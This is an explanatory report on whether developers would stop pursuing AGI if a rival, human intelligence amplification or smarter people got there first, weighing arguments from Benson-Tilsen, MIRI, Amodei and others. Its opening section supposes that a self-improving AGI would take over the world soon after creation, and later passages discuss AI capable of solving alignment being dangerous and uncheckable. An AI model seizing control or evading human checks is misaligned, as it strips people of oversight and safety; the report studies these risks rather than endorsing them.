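# Would developers stop pursuing AGI if someone or something else got there first?

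## What it would mean for someone else to get there first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build one, and their governments are increasingly interested in who succeeds. Writers on the dangers of AI often describe this as a race. The competitors are developers, meaning companies or state projects that build frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day. This report asks whether the race would end if one of them won it, or if some other route to greater intelligence made winning pointless.

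Not everybody uses the loose definition of AGI above. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety theory before turning to genetic methods of raising human intelligence, addresses this report's question most directly in his posts, which he signs TsviBT. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he reserves the term for a system with fluid intelligence (the ability to work out new things, rather than a large store of things already worked out) and advantages that would let it improve itself repeatedly. He thinks such a system probably doesn't exist yet, and would likely take over the world shortly after someone created it. If a company reached AGI in the loose sense, its competitors could still decide whether to carry on, but a system of the kind Benson-Tilsen describes might take over before they had the chance.

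Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, rather than safer. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen roughly divides it into "Red" and "Blue" research. Red research takes ideas that have already shown some promise and scales them up in huge training runs, which need data centres that a government can find and regulate. Blue research is blue-sky work that people can do by talking to each other and running experiments on ordinary computers, so it is hard to detect and even hard to define. A race could therefore appear to end, with the data centres idle, while Blue research continued.

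People who want the race to end may see AGI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Benson-Tilsen assumes that alignment is extremely hard and that AGI would kill everyone unless somebody had solved alignment first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also considers the risks serious, but he believes that developers can build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risks very small (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen has far more reason to hope that developers would quit than someone who agrees with Amodei.

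### Three different events

"Someone else gets there first" can mean that a rival company or state builds AGI, that another technology delivers what people wanted from AGI, or that smarter people arrive and change what society thinks of AGI. A developer might respond quite differently to each.

Many in the industry believe that the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead of its rivals, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026), an opinion column. The columnist doubts this, arguing that the leader might get a month or two and that fast followers might then overtake it, as they regularly do now. The releases listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) fit that pattern, with new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all within ten days. If AGI arrived in the same way, a company that came second would be a few weeks behind and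 would have little reason to shut down. These releases are weak evidence about AGI, though, because none of the models gave its maker the runaway self-improvement that the belief in a permanent lead depends on.

Something other than AGI might deliver the benefits expected from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a typical account of those benefits: medical advances that greatly lengthen healthy life, material abundance, and better tools for governing. A substitute for AGI can remove one of a person's motives for building it and leave another in place. Amodei, for example, began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he had become convinced that it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. If another technology cured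 those diseases, he would no longer have this reason to build AI. But he also argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and curing diseases would not prevent that.

The arrival of smarter people could lead developers to stop pursuing AGI even if those people delivered none of the benefits hoped for from it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen imagines a capabilities researcher who dismisses warnings from clever outsiders by saying that they do not understand the technology. That would be harder to do if many people who were plainly cleverer than the researcher, and knew more about AI, nearly all said that nobody should build AGI. But if the smarter people decided that AGI was safe enough, their prestige would instead encourage developers to build it.

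### Who would have to stop

The term "developers" covers at least four parties that decide whether the work continues, and abandoning the race means something different for each.

A company abandons the race when it stops training more capable models, even if it keeps selling the ones it has. A delay falls well short of that. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up part of the lost time.

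A state can abandon the race by closing its own project or by forbidding companies on its territory to go further. Unlike companies, states can inspect data centres and sign treaties, but a law in one country does not bind a laboratory in another. If only one company quits, its country may hardly slow down, because competitors can hire its staff.

An individual capabilities researcher can resign, or move to safety work under the same employer. The employer can then fill the post, so the researcher's departure may have no effect on the race that an outsider could measure. A researcher can also want the race to slow down and still stay in it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company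 and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Signing did not commit anyone to leave. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), said that some of the people building AI want an external force to stop them but feel they cannot stop on their own. This is one observer's impression, and it doesn't show how many feel that way.

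The public can withdraw permission for AGI development through elections and laws, or by making the work shameful, though it has no project of its own to abandon. Benson-Tilsen claims that most people already do not want anyone to advance AI towards AGI and that a minority does so anyway. He says a strong moral majority ordinarily restrains such a minority. Whether it could do so here depends partly on the kind of research. Money can outweigh mild disapproval in the big companies, and the theorists are hard to find.

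These parties' aims can also conflict. The public may turn against AGI while its government wants it for military reasons, and a government that wants to stop may fear that another government will continue.

### Human intelligence amplification

The "something else" in this debate is most often human intelligence amplification (HIA), which means any method that makes living people smarter, or makes future people smarter than they would have been. Benson-Tilsen focuses mostly on what he calls strong HIA, a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. He also counts wisdom, good judgement and political charisma as parts of intelligence, but he accepts that in practice the target would be IQ, because it is fairly easy to measure and a trait is hard to increase without a way to measure it.

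He surveyed the main routes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He advocates one of them, embryo selection and editing, and says in *New cause area* (2026) that he is not a trained biologist and that his articles have not been peer-reviewed. So his numbers are best read as an enthusiast's estimates.

Embryo selection and editing are forms of reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genomes of future children. Companies already screen embryos for disease risk using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen cites scores that explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between such a score and IQ is the square root of that share, or a little over one third. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations,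 or about 50 points at 15 points per standard deviation. This estimate assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up at scores far above those of anyone now alive.

A gain of that size would require heavy editing of stem cells, or repeated rounds of selection on cells in a dish, and the techniques are not ready. The main obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Biologists do not fully know how to set these marks in an altered cell so that it can develop into a healthy baby. Even if they learned how tomorrow, the children would need 15 or 20 years to grow up.

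Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would make anyone much better at hard problems, because nobody knows how to write software that does something useful with neural signals. He is more hopeful about linking distant regions of one brain, or linking two people's brains. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that linking regions within a brain would take more than a million to make a major difference. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

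Drugs or gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for a new generation. One proposal is to edit IQ-raising variants into the brain cells of living people. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations, because delivering the editing machinery is difficult and many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood. Another proposal is to find signalling molecules that would return an adult brain to a childlike state of learning, but he says he has not looked into this enough to judge it. In his 2026 FAQ, he argues that adult methods would probably take decades as well without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because each experiment takes months or years and there is no large body of data to start from.

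Whole-brain emulation means scanning a human brain, simulating it on a computer, and then improving the simulation. It fits awkwardly into the list because an emulated mind could run faster than a human one and its owner could copy it, and these are among the properties that make people worry about AGI. Benson-Tilsen warns that even partial success could amount to a major and dangerous AGI advance. If a laboratory achieved emulation first, it would be fair to say that a rival had built AGI.

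HIA needs public permission just as AGI does. Benson-Tilsen describes opinion on reprogenetics as split roughly 45 to 55 for preventing disease and 30 to 70 for raising intelligence. An early reply to his post on the Effective Altruism Forum called for effective altruists to condemn the whole subject as eugenics.

### How the question arose

The comparison between smarter machines and smarter people is older than today's AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the two in a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The discussion continued on LessWrong, the forum he started, where the index page *Intelligence amplification* lists an open thread from 2010 and a 2011 post on strategy by Wei Dai, among others. By 2013, people there were arguing over whether amplification would make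 people more careful about AI or just speed up everything, including AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the comparison to many more readers. Bostrom treated AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces as separate paths to superhuman intellect.

Most of this writing was about whether smarter people could solve the alignment problem in time. That is still Yudkowsky's main hope. By Benson-Tilsen's account, he sees HIA as a way out, perhaps the best one, provided that something else has delayed AGI for a while. The idea that smarter people might remove the wish to build AGI became more prominent later. Benson-Tilsen discussed it briefly in November 2025. In January 2026 he published a list of ways HIA might make matters worse, and later that year his FAQ gave a possible drop in the motive to build AGI as one of five reasons to work on HIA now.

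### AI development at the end of 2026

In early December 2026 the leading developers are still pursuing AGI, though two of them say they want limits. OpenAI has released 722 mathematical manuscripts containing, by Mint's count, claimed answers to 377 open questions. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Mainstream businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than these results might suggest. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, according to Mint. On 30 November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers must slow down enough to do it safely. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI in *People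 must remain in control of the future* (2026), and proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that these limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

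## The case that amplified human intelligence would weaken the drive to build AGI

Benson-Tilsen's main hope for HIA is that smarter people would find a way to avoid extinction. He also thinks they could make AGI less attractive, for three reasons given in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. They could supply the benefits that people hope to get from AGI. If they ran AI research themselves, they would see its dangers more clearly. And if they condemned AGI, the researchers still working on it might become discouraged.

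### The abundance argument

The argument about benefits has four steps:

1. People mostly justify AGI by what it would bring, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, faster science, and cheap energy, housing and food.
2. Human ingenuity already produces these things, and millions of geniuses would produce them much faster.
3. If those geniuses were already at work, anyone who wanted AGI for its benefits would have less reason to accept its risks.
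4. Anyone who wanted AGI for some other reason would find it harder to use the benefits as a public justification.

The first step accurately describes what people say, and even prominent critics of the race accept that the benefits could be real. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns about loss of control, grants in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that humanity could benefit immensely, including in health. But he says people would first have to work out how to control AI and how to coordinate the countries and companies building it.

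The last step may be the most important, because it doesn't depend on what developers privately want. A chief executive who wants power still needs investors, staff and a tolerant government, and can win them over more easily by promising to cure cancer than by admitting that motive.

Benson-Tilsen expects abundance to help indirectly too. A richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties, and its members would have less reason to risk upending it. He also suspects that bullying, stifling schools and a lack of peers push some gifted children towards AGI, which they can work on without anyone's permission. He doesn't know how common this is (it could be 4 per cent or 40 per cent) and calls much of his argument speculative. His evidence that abundance improves societies is the centuries-long trend towards better health, less war and more liberty, which industrial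 wealth may have caused. The AI race is evidence against him, since it began in some of the richest societies in history and their wealth pays for the data centres.

David T, a commenter on *New cause area*, disputed the argument's premise. He doesn't believe anyone is building AGI out of concern that there will be too few clever humans. He thinks people are building it because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable, and better at solving problems than the smartest possible humans, and available much sooner. He added that some of them even see AGI as a way to make humans smarter.

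### A lone developer and a global ban

Benson-Tilsen replied that he was not confident about this in any direction. He had the impression that people do often justify AGI by saying humanity lacks the brainpower to solve problems such as cancer and ageing. But he distinguished between two situations in which a developer might have to defend the work.

A single person or company asked to stop AGI research can answer that somebody else will do it anyway. Human intelligence amplification (HIA) doesn't weaken that answer at all, because the developer's rivals will still be there however many brilliant biologists there are.

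A strong global ban would stop rivals as well, so its opponents have to argue instead that AI is worth having, for example because it could cure cancer. Supporters of the ban could then reply that HIA would bring the same benefits fairly soon, without the risk of extinction. Amodei raises both kinds of objection when he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A good substitute for AGI would answer the claim that stopping is undesirable, but it would do little to make stopping feasible, which depends on whether countries can trust and inspect each other.

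On this account, HIA would mostly help a ban already under discussion, and would rarely persuade a company to quit by itself. Riccardo Zucco, another commenter in the same thread, doubted even that. He thought society was unlikely to give up AGI if it could get there first, even if HIA had shown that nobody needed it. Benson-Tilsen said he was "quite uncertain on this point". He wanted to know under what conditions capabilities researchers would quit, but he had no time to investigate and urged someone else to do so.

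As of August 2026, he writes in his *FAQ* that the effect of HIA on the motive to build AGI is "presumably not very large". He says many people who work on AI capabilities presumably want money, power or status, and would find some other justification. He adds that it is hard to put upper or lower limits on how much a society's hopes for its long-term future matter. So the person who has argued most directly for this effect treats it as a minor benefit of HIA. The later section on why researchers stay and why some have left covers the evidence on what they want.

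A reader of the FAQ suggested that HIA might also remove another motive for wanting AGI, the fear that falling birth rates will lead to economic decline. If reprogenetics made parents less worried about having an unhealthy or unsuccessful child, they might have more children. Benson-Tilsen thought this was plausibly a smallish factor. Other readers were less convinced. One pointed out that housing costs and competition for prestigious jobs also keep families small, and that enhanced children would compete with each other for the same jobs.

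### Smarter leaders and discouraged researchers

Benson-Tilsen's second argument is about the people who lead capabilities research. He says most of them would not want to build AGI if they understood that it would kill everyone, and more intelligent people find it easier to foresee consequences. For example, someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and know at once to be afraid, and how soon the danger will arrive. He thinks a clever enough research leader would react in the same way to a machine that could redesign itself.

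He accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, especially when their income depends on it. But he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and few people jump off a roof believing they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger feel concrete. Viruses are invisible, yet anyone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a needle that has just been in an infected patient.

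Yudkowsky changed his mind in this way. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. After looking into the problem, he decided that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI's mission and strategy update (2024).

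The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic evidently understood that AI might kill everyone. In 2023 they joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies still went on building more capable systems. To stop for Benson-Tilsen's reason, these leaders would have to conclude that AI almost certainly would kill everyone, and at least one of them, Amodei, believes that developers can make the risk very small. If he is right, smarter leaders would presumably discover this too and continue with more confidence. The argument therefore works only if alignment is about as hard as Benson-Tilsen thinks.

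Benson-Tilsen's third argument, which he calls "Proof by Intimidation", concerns the morale of researchers who face the plainly cleverer critics described in the previous section. He expects that some amplified people would be clever enough to work on AI but not clever enough to see the danger, and that companies would recruit them. But he claims that if enough of the cleverest people independently saw the danger, AGI research would stop seeming respectable, and researchers would find it harder to stay motivated and work together.

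The influence of existing eminent critics is a weak test of this idea. A participant in the discussion under the FAQ said they would have expected scientists who have already changed sides, such as Geoffrey Hinton, to persuade their colleagues. Hinton helped found modern AI, so his colleagues can't plausibly say he doesn't understand the technology. Near-unanimity among thousands of such people might have a different effect, but the amplified people would have to agree with each other far more than today's leading AI scientists do.

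### What Yudkowsky and MIRI support

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are the best-known supporters of HIA as a way out of the danger from AGI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains their reasons. They think alignment is possible, but they compare today's researchers to medieval alchemists, who could not tell whether they had learned to make gold or only felt that they had. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves, and expect a solution to work only when it would.

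Yudkowsky and Soares prefer amplifying human intelligence to asking AI systems to solve alignment, because an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Amplified humans would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares still worry that such a group might seize power, so they suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and putting them in a well-designed institution.

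Soares has also proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. MIRI says governments would find this work easier to oversee. A regulator may struggle to judge when it has become safe to resume AI research, whereas enhancement is less risky and has clearer signs of success. Enhancement could also deliver many of the near-term benefits of an aligned AGI. This comes close to the abundance argument, but MIRI's leaders say in the same update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

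Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect human intelligence amplification (HIA) to end the race to AGI. In the supplement, they call it "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They argue that amplified researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not do it in six years while competing with the rest of the industry, so the companies have to shut down first. They also say that people who dislike human enhancement can still join them in demanding a shutdown, and settle the argument about enhancement afterwards. Their support for HIA is evidence that some people want to use it during a pause, but not that it would cause one.

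### Could amplified people replace AGI?

The second step of the abundance argument depends on how much smarter HIA could make people. Embryo selection is the only form of reprogenetics that clinics can already offer, and published estimates of its potential effect on IQ are modest. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred about 19. These are upper limits, because they assume that parents could read all the relevant genetic differences between the embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) used the polygenic scores that existed at the time and found that the top-scoring embryo would gain only about 2.5 points over the average one.

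Better scores have narrowed the gap somewhat. The expected gain is the best embryo's lead over the average one, in standard deviations, multiplied by the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. The best of ten embryos leads by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. About half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings, so a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, the figure Benson-Tilsen cites, would give a standard deviation of about 3.7 points within a family. The expected gain is therefore between five and six points. This estimate is generous, because such scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

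Parents might well want those five or six points, but gains that small would not produce the millions of geniuses that Benson-Tilsen imagines. Repeated selection could add far more. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos five times in a row would add at most 65 points. To do this without waiting for each generation to grow up, biologists would have to turn embryonic cells into eggs and sperm in the laboratory, combine them, and select again from the new embryos.

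In August 2026 Benson-Tilsen still listed making human eggs and sperm from stem cells as a future technology. Laboratories and start-ups were working on related problems, such as maturing eggs outside the body and repairing the machinery that eggs use to divide. He is optimistic partly for commercial reasons. Growing eggs from a small tissue sample would spare women a painful procedure that costs more than $10,000, and would let some infertile and same-sex couples have genetic children. The technology for lowering disease risk is also almost identical to the technology for raising IQ, so developing one would mean developing most of the other.

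Readers have questioned whether the gains would add up as he expects. One reader of the *FAQ* argued that geneticists have evidence only of small, separate effects, and that it would be a grave error to assume that hundreds of them can be combined in one person without side effects. Measuring those side effects would take decades. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview of HIA methods objected that if evolution could have made a brain change that raised intelligence at no cost, it should have done so already. The same discussion includes the counterargument that this would hold only if evolution had finished its work, and evolution takes time.

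Some evidence counts against the most common worry, that genes for high IQ also cause mental illness. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen cites a genetic study of 269,867 people by Jeanne Savage and colleagues, which found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with less attention deficit disorder, less depression, less schizophrenia and longer life. Autism was an exception, with a weak positive correlation of 0.25. But these correlations come from people within the ordinary range, so they are weak evidence about someone whose genome lies far outside it. Benson-Tilsen expects that parents and doctors would stop at a shift of several standard deviations, because pushing any trait too far would eventually damage health.

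Brain implants are much further from making anyone a genius. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another part of the supplement, that wires in the brain can let a paralysed person type and use a mouse. A healthy person can already take in information from a computer quickly by looking at a screen. To do better, an implant would have to connect with a person's beliefs and skills, and Yudkowsky and Soares share Benson-Tilsen's doubt that anyone knows how to do this. Benson-Tilsen estimates that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take several years of research, and that strong HIA may need several such increases. Researchers also can't test on animals whether an implant would make people smarter, because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans.

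Even if reprogenetics succeeded, AGI would have large advantages over amplified people. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run many copies at once, whereas each new genius takes about 20 years to raise. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if an implant let a person control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster. They compare trying to keep up with AI by improving humans to trying to build a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A commenter on the MIRI update similarly said that people produced by embryo selection would still think a million times more slowly than machines.

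These comparisons show that humans could not win a race with superintelligence, but the abundance argument only requires amplified people to make progress quickly enough that the public does not feel it is giving up too much by forgoing AGI. A country might accept a cure for cancer in 30 years instead of 10 if it believed that building AGI could kill everyone. If it believed that AGI was fairly safe, the 20 extra years of cancer deaths would be a strong reason to build it.

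It is also unclear how much of the promised abundance depends on genius. Tyler Kolota, another commenter on *New cause area*, thought the world might be held back more by failing to apply ideas it already has. He favoured removing lead from children's surroundings, which he said can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be excellent if true, but answered that the gain from removing lead comes only once and that humanity also needs more exceptionally clever people. Clever people may also not work on what the public hopes for. In *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, Michael Chinen (2026) jokes that we tried a town of geniuses before and got a bomb, so a town isn't enough.

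AI is already producing some of what amplified people are supposed to produce, including the mathematical proofs described in the previous section. HIA therefore has to compete with existing systems, while its own results are decades away.

### Could amplified people arrive in time?

Suppose that biologists take ten years to make strong reprogenetics work, and that the first children take another 20 to grow up. Twenty years is the top of Benson-Tilsen's range, and he points out that von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about that age. Zucco would allow 20 to 25. Suppose also that each year, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance *p* of arriving. The chance that there is still no AGI after 30 years is then (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is about 21 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent and about 4 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent.

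| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI more likely than not by | No AGI by year 30 | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | year 23 | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| 5% | year 14 | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% | year 7 | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Many people close to the field expect AGI well before year 30. Early in 2026, by Chinen's account, Amodei predicted that AI would match a country full of geniuses in about two years, with a range of roughly one to four. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sees a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years, which corresponds to a constant yearly chance of a little over 7 per cent and about a 10 per cent chance of no AGI after 30 years. A reader who debated the point with Benson-Tilsen under *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected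 AGI in 5 to 20 years. These people do not all define AGI the same way, and Benson-Tilsen's definition is among the most demanding.

He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he objects to people who are more than 80 per cent confident that it will. (An 80 per cent chance within 15 years is about 10 per cent a year, the bottom row of the table.) He thinks current systems gained most of their abilities by absorbing what humans had already worked out. They need far more examples than a person does to learn something, and he considers them much worse at forming good new concepts. He also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important AI research, because writing code was never what limited that research.

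In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen responds to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that things that grow tend to succeed unless something blocks them. Animal breeders, for instance, got results without understanding what went on inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders started with animals that evolution had already made very capable, and that AI researchers have nothing comparable to select from.

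AI's success in mathematics is the strongest recent evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. A reader of the FAQ gave a possible explanation: a model trained by trial and error on hard problems can acquire skills that the people who wrote the problems lacked. The same reader thought it very likely that models of about 2031 could learn to build their successors without human help, but expected this process to be slow, so many years might pass before an AI worked out how to improve itself quickly. If so, AGI in the loose sense could arrive long before the kind Benson-Tilsen fears.

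The constant yearly chance is a questionable assumption, and it tends to make HIA look worse than it should to someone who is very unsure when AGI will arrive. Someone might think AGI is equally likely to be close, with a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, or far off, with a 1 per cent chance each year. This person should think AGI more likely than not within 11 years, but should still give a 37 per cent chance to there being none after 30 years, because if AGI is far off it will probably not have arrived by then. A constant yearly chance with the same halfway point would give about 14 per cent. Benson-Tilsen's beliefs are roughly similar to this person's, since he gives a substantial probability both to AGI within ten years and to none for many decades.

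His other reply is that HIA is worth speeding up even if it will probably come too late. Suppose that amplified people would make the world safe in year 50, and that extra funding could bring this forward to year 40. The funding would save the world if AGI would otherwise have arrived between those dates. From the table, the chance of that is about 5 percentage points (13 minus 8) at 5 per cent a year, and about 1 point at 10 per cent a year. Benson-Tilsen considers removing even one percentage point of extinction risk very valuable, and few people would disagree if the money could achieve it.

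This simple calculation leaves out most of what could go wrong. It assumes that AGI would certainly destroy the world if it arrived before the amplified people had finished, and that the amplified people would certainly succeed. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent would have to cut the 5 points to 1. It is also uncertain whether anyone could bring the date forward by ten years.

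Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), contains a more detailed model. It assumes that nothing happens for 20 years after an amplification method is invented, while the children grow up. They then have to solve alignment in ten successive stages averaging two years each, so the whole plan takes about 40 years. For each possible finishing date, he calculates the chance that AGI would arrive in the years that an earlier start would save, then averages the results. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk of ruin by 1.8 percentage points, and having it in 5 years instead of 10 reduces it by 2.3 points. At 3 per cent a year, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 3.1 points.

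Under the same assumptions, the plan itself is unlikely to succeed. If the method is ready in ten years and AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the amplified people finish before AGI arrives in only about 8 per cent of cases. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, they do so in fewer than 1 per cent. Benson-Tilsen says that readers should reduce his figures further to allow for the possibility that the group never solves alignment, or that AGI turns out not to be ruinous. In 2026 he described some of the essay's background assumptions as "rather questionable".

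One of those assumptions is that progress on HIA doesn't affect when AGI arrives. If the abundance argument is right, progress on HIA would make people less keen to build AGI and so delay it, and both calculations understate the benefit. If HIA speeds up AI research, as the next section discusses, they overstate it.

HIA might also affect the motive to build AGI before any amplified child had grown up. When Zucco objected that the children would come too late, Benson-Tilsen answered that he was overlooking a big contribution of HIA, which was to show that humanity doesn't need to risk everything on AGI. A credible plan might be enough to show this. For example, if monkeys with heavily edited genomes were growing up healthy and the first human trials were scheduled, a government could cite both in defending a ban on AGI. But a plan would persuade some people much more than others. A 30-year-old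 might be willing to wait for amplified scientists to cure the diseases of old age. A 70-year-old, or the parent of a child who is dying now, would get nothing from those scientists and has good reason to prefer AGI, whose makers promise results within a few years.

A pause in AI development would make the wait for HIA less of an obstacle, and Benson-Tilsen regards a pause as the top priority. He argues that a pause would be wasted unless people used it to find a lasting solution, and that getting HIA a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Governments that had agreed to stop would face growing pressure to resume AI development as the promised cures failed to appear. A generation of unusually able children, already at school, would give those governments a reason to maintain the pause.

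## The case that the race would continue or speed up

Those children might also grow up to work on AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every way he could think of that smarter people might increase the danger from AGI. He was looking for anything that might persuade him to give up his own project. He warns that many items misstate or overstate what he believes, but some do worry him. Other critics have since added arguments.

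### What AGI offers that geniuses do not

David T objected, under *New cause area*, that people build AGI because they think they can and expect it to outdo the cleverest humans. He thinks near-term AGI will have a fairly low ceiling, but his objection is about what developers believe, so it holds even if they are wrong.

If they are right, geniuses are a poor substitute for AGI for a company. A company has to pay a genius a salary, and the genius needs sleep, may disagree about the work and may leave for a competitor. If the company owns an AI system, it can sell access to every copy it runs. An investor who wants to own a supply of intelligence would therefore still prefer AGI, even in a world full of geniuses. Those geniuses might also make AGI a better investment by making it cheaper to develop.

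As of 2026, AI is a huge industry, while the only reprogenetics on sale is embryo screening that might add a few IQ points. In 2013, a reader replying to an analysis by Luke Muehlhauser (discussed below) suggested that the economics might favour enhancing people instead. If amplifying human intelligence proved easier than building AI, each gain would help produce the next, and nobody would find it worthwhile to fund research on superhuman AI.

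Some people want to build AGI simply because it may be possible, and HIA offers them nothing. A biologist's cure for cancer won't satisfy someone who wants to be the first to create an artificial mind. But anyone who needs a data centre also needs funding for it. Benson-Tilsen replied to David T that a substitute for AGI would weaken the public case against a global ban. This could sway the voters and governments who would have to permit the spending, and perhaps some investors. It would do much less to stop a theorist with an ordinary computer, who needs nobody's permission.

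Other people want AGI partly because it could enhance humans. Riccardo Zucco proposed in the same discussion first creating a safe, aligned AI and then using it to develop HIA faster. For anyone who accepts this plan, wanting smarter people could be another reason to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and had concluded that nobody was remotely on track to solve the problem in time.

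### Where the extra brainpower would go

Smarter people could also speed up AI research. The size of the speedup would depend on whether the research was Red, which scales up proven ideas, or Blue, which looks for new ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks Red research is more likely at any given moment to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run. He admits that the division is crude and some of his classifications are debatable.

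Blue research most lacks difficult ideas, so cleverer people would speed it up directly. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the work would also attract them, because it is technical and ambitious, and one person can do a lot of it alone. Red research depends more on chips and money, so a clever recruit makes less difference there. But Red companies pay well and are organised enough to seek out amplified people. Researchers have kept joining them despite many public warnings about extinction, and amplified children would grow up with the same warnings and salaries on offer.

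Alignment research might gain much less from the same talent. A capabilities researcher can test an idea on an existing system. Benson-Tilsen thinks most of the important alignment problems will appear only in real AGIs, so nobody can experiment on them yet. New ideas in capabilities research also give other researchers more to try. For example, a new training method can be combined with many models and datasets.

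In alignment, progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Researchers have proved that several types of proof cannot settle the question, and a newcomer who doesn't know these results will probably waste time on one of them. Adding thousands of newcomers therefore helps less than it would in capabilities research. Alignment also requires patience and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, and IQ predicts both poorly.

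Speeding up capabilities and alignment research equally could still make matters worse. Suppose that at present speeds AGI is 30 years away, a solution to alignment is 60 years away, and governments need 20 years to negotiate a ban. If smarter researchers double the speed of both kinds of research, AGI arrives in 15 years and alignment in 30. Alignment is still solved too late, and the ban now comes five years after AGI instead of ten years before it. For alignment to come first, HIA would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as capabilities research.

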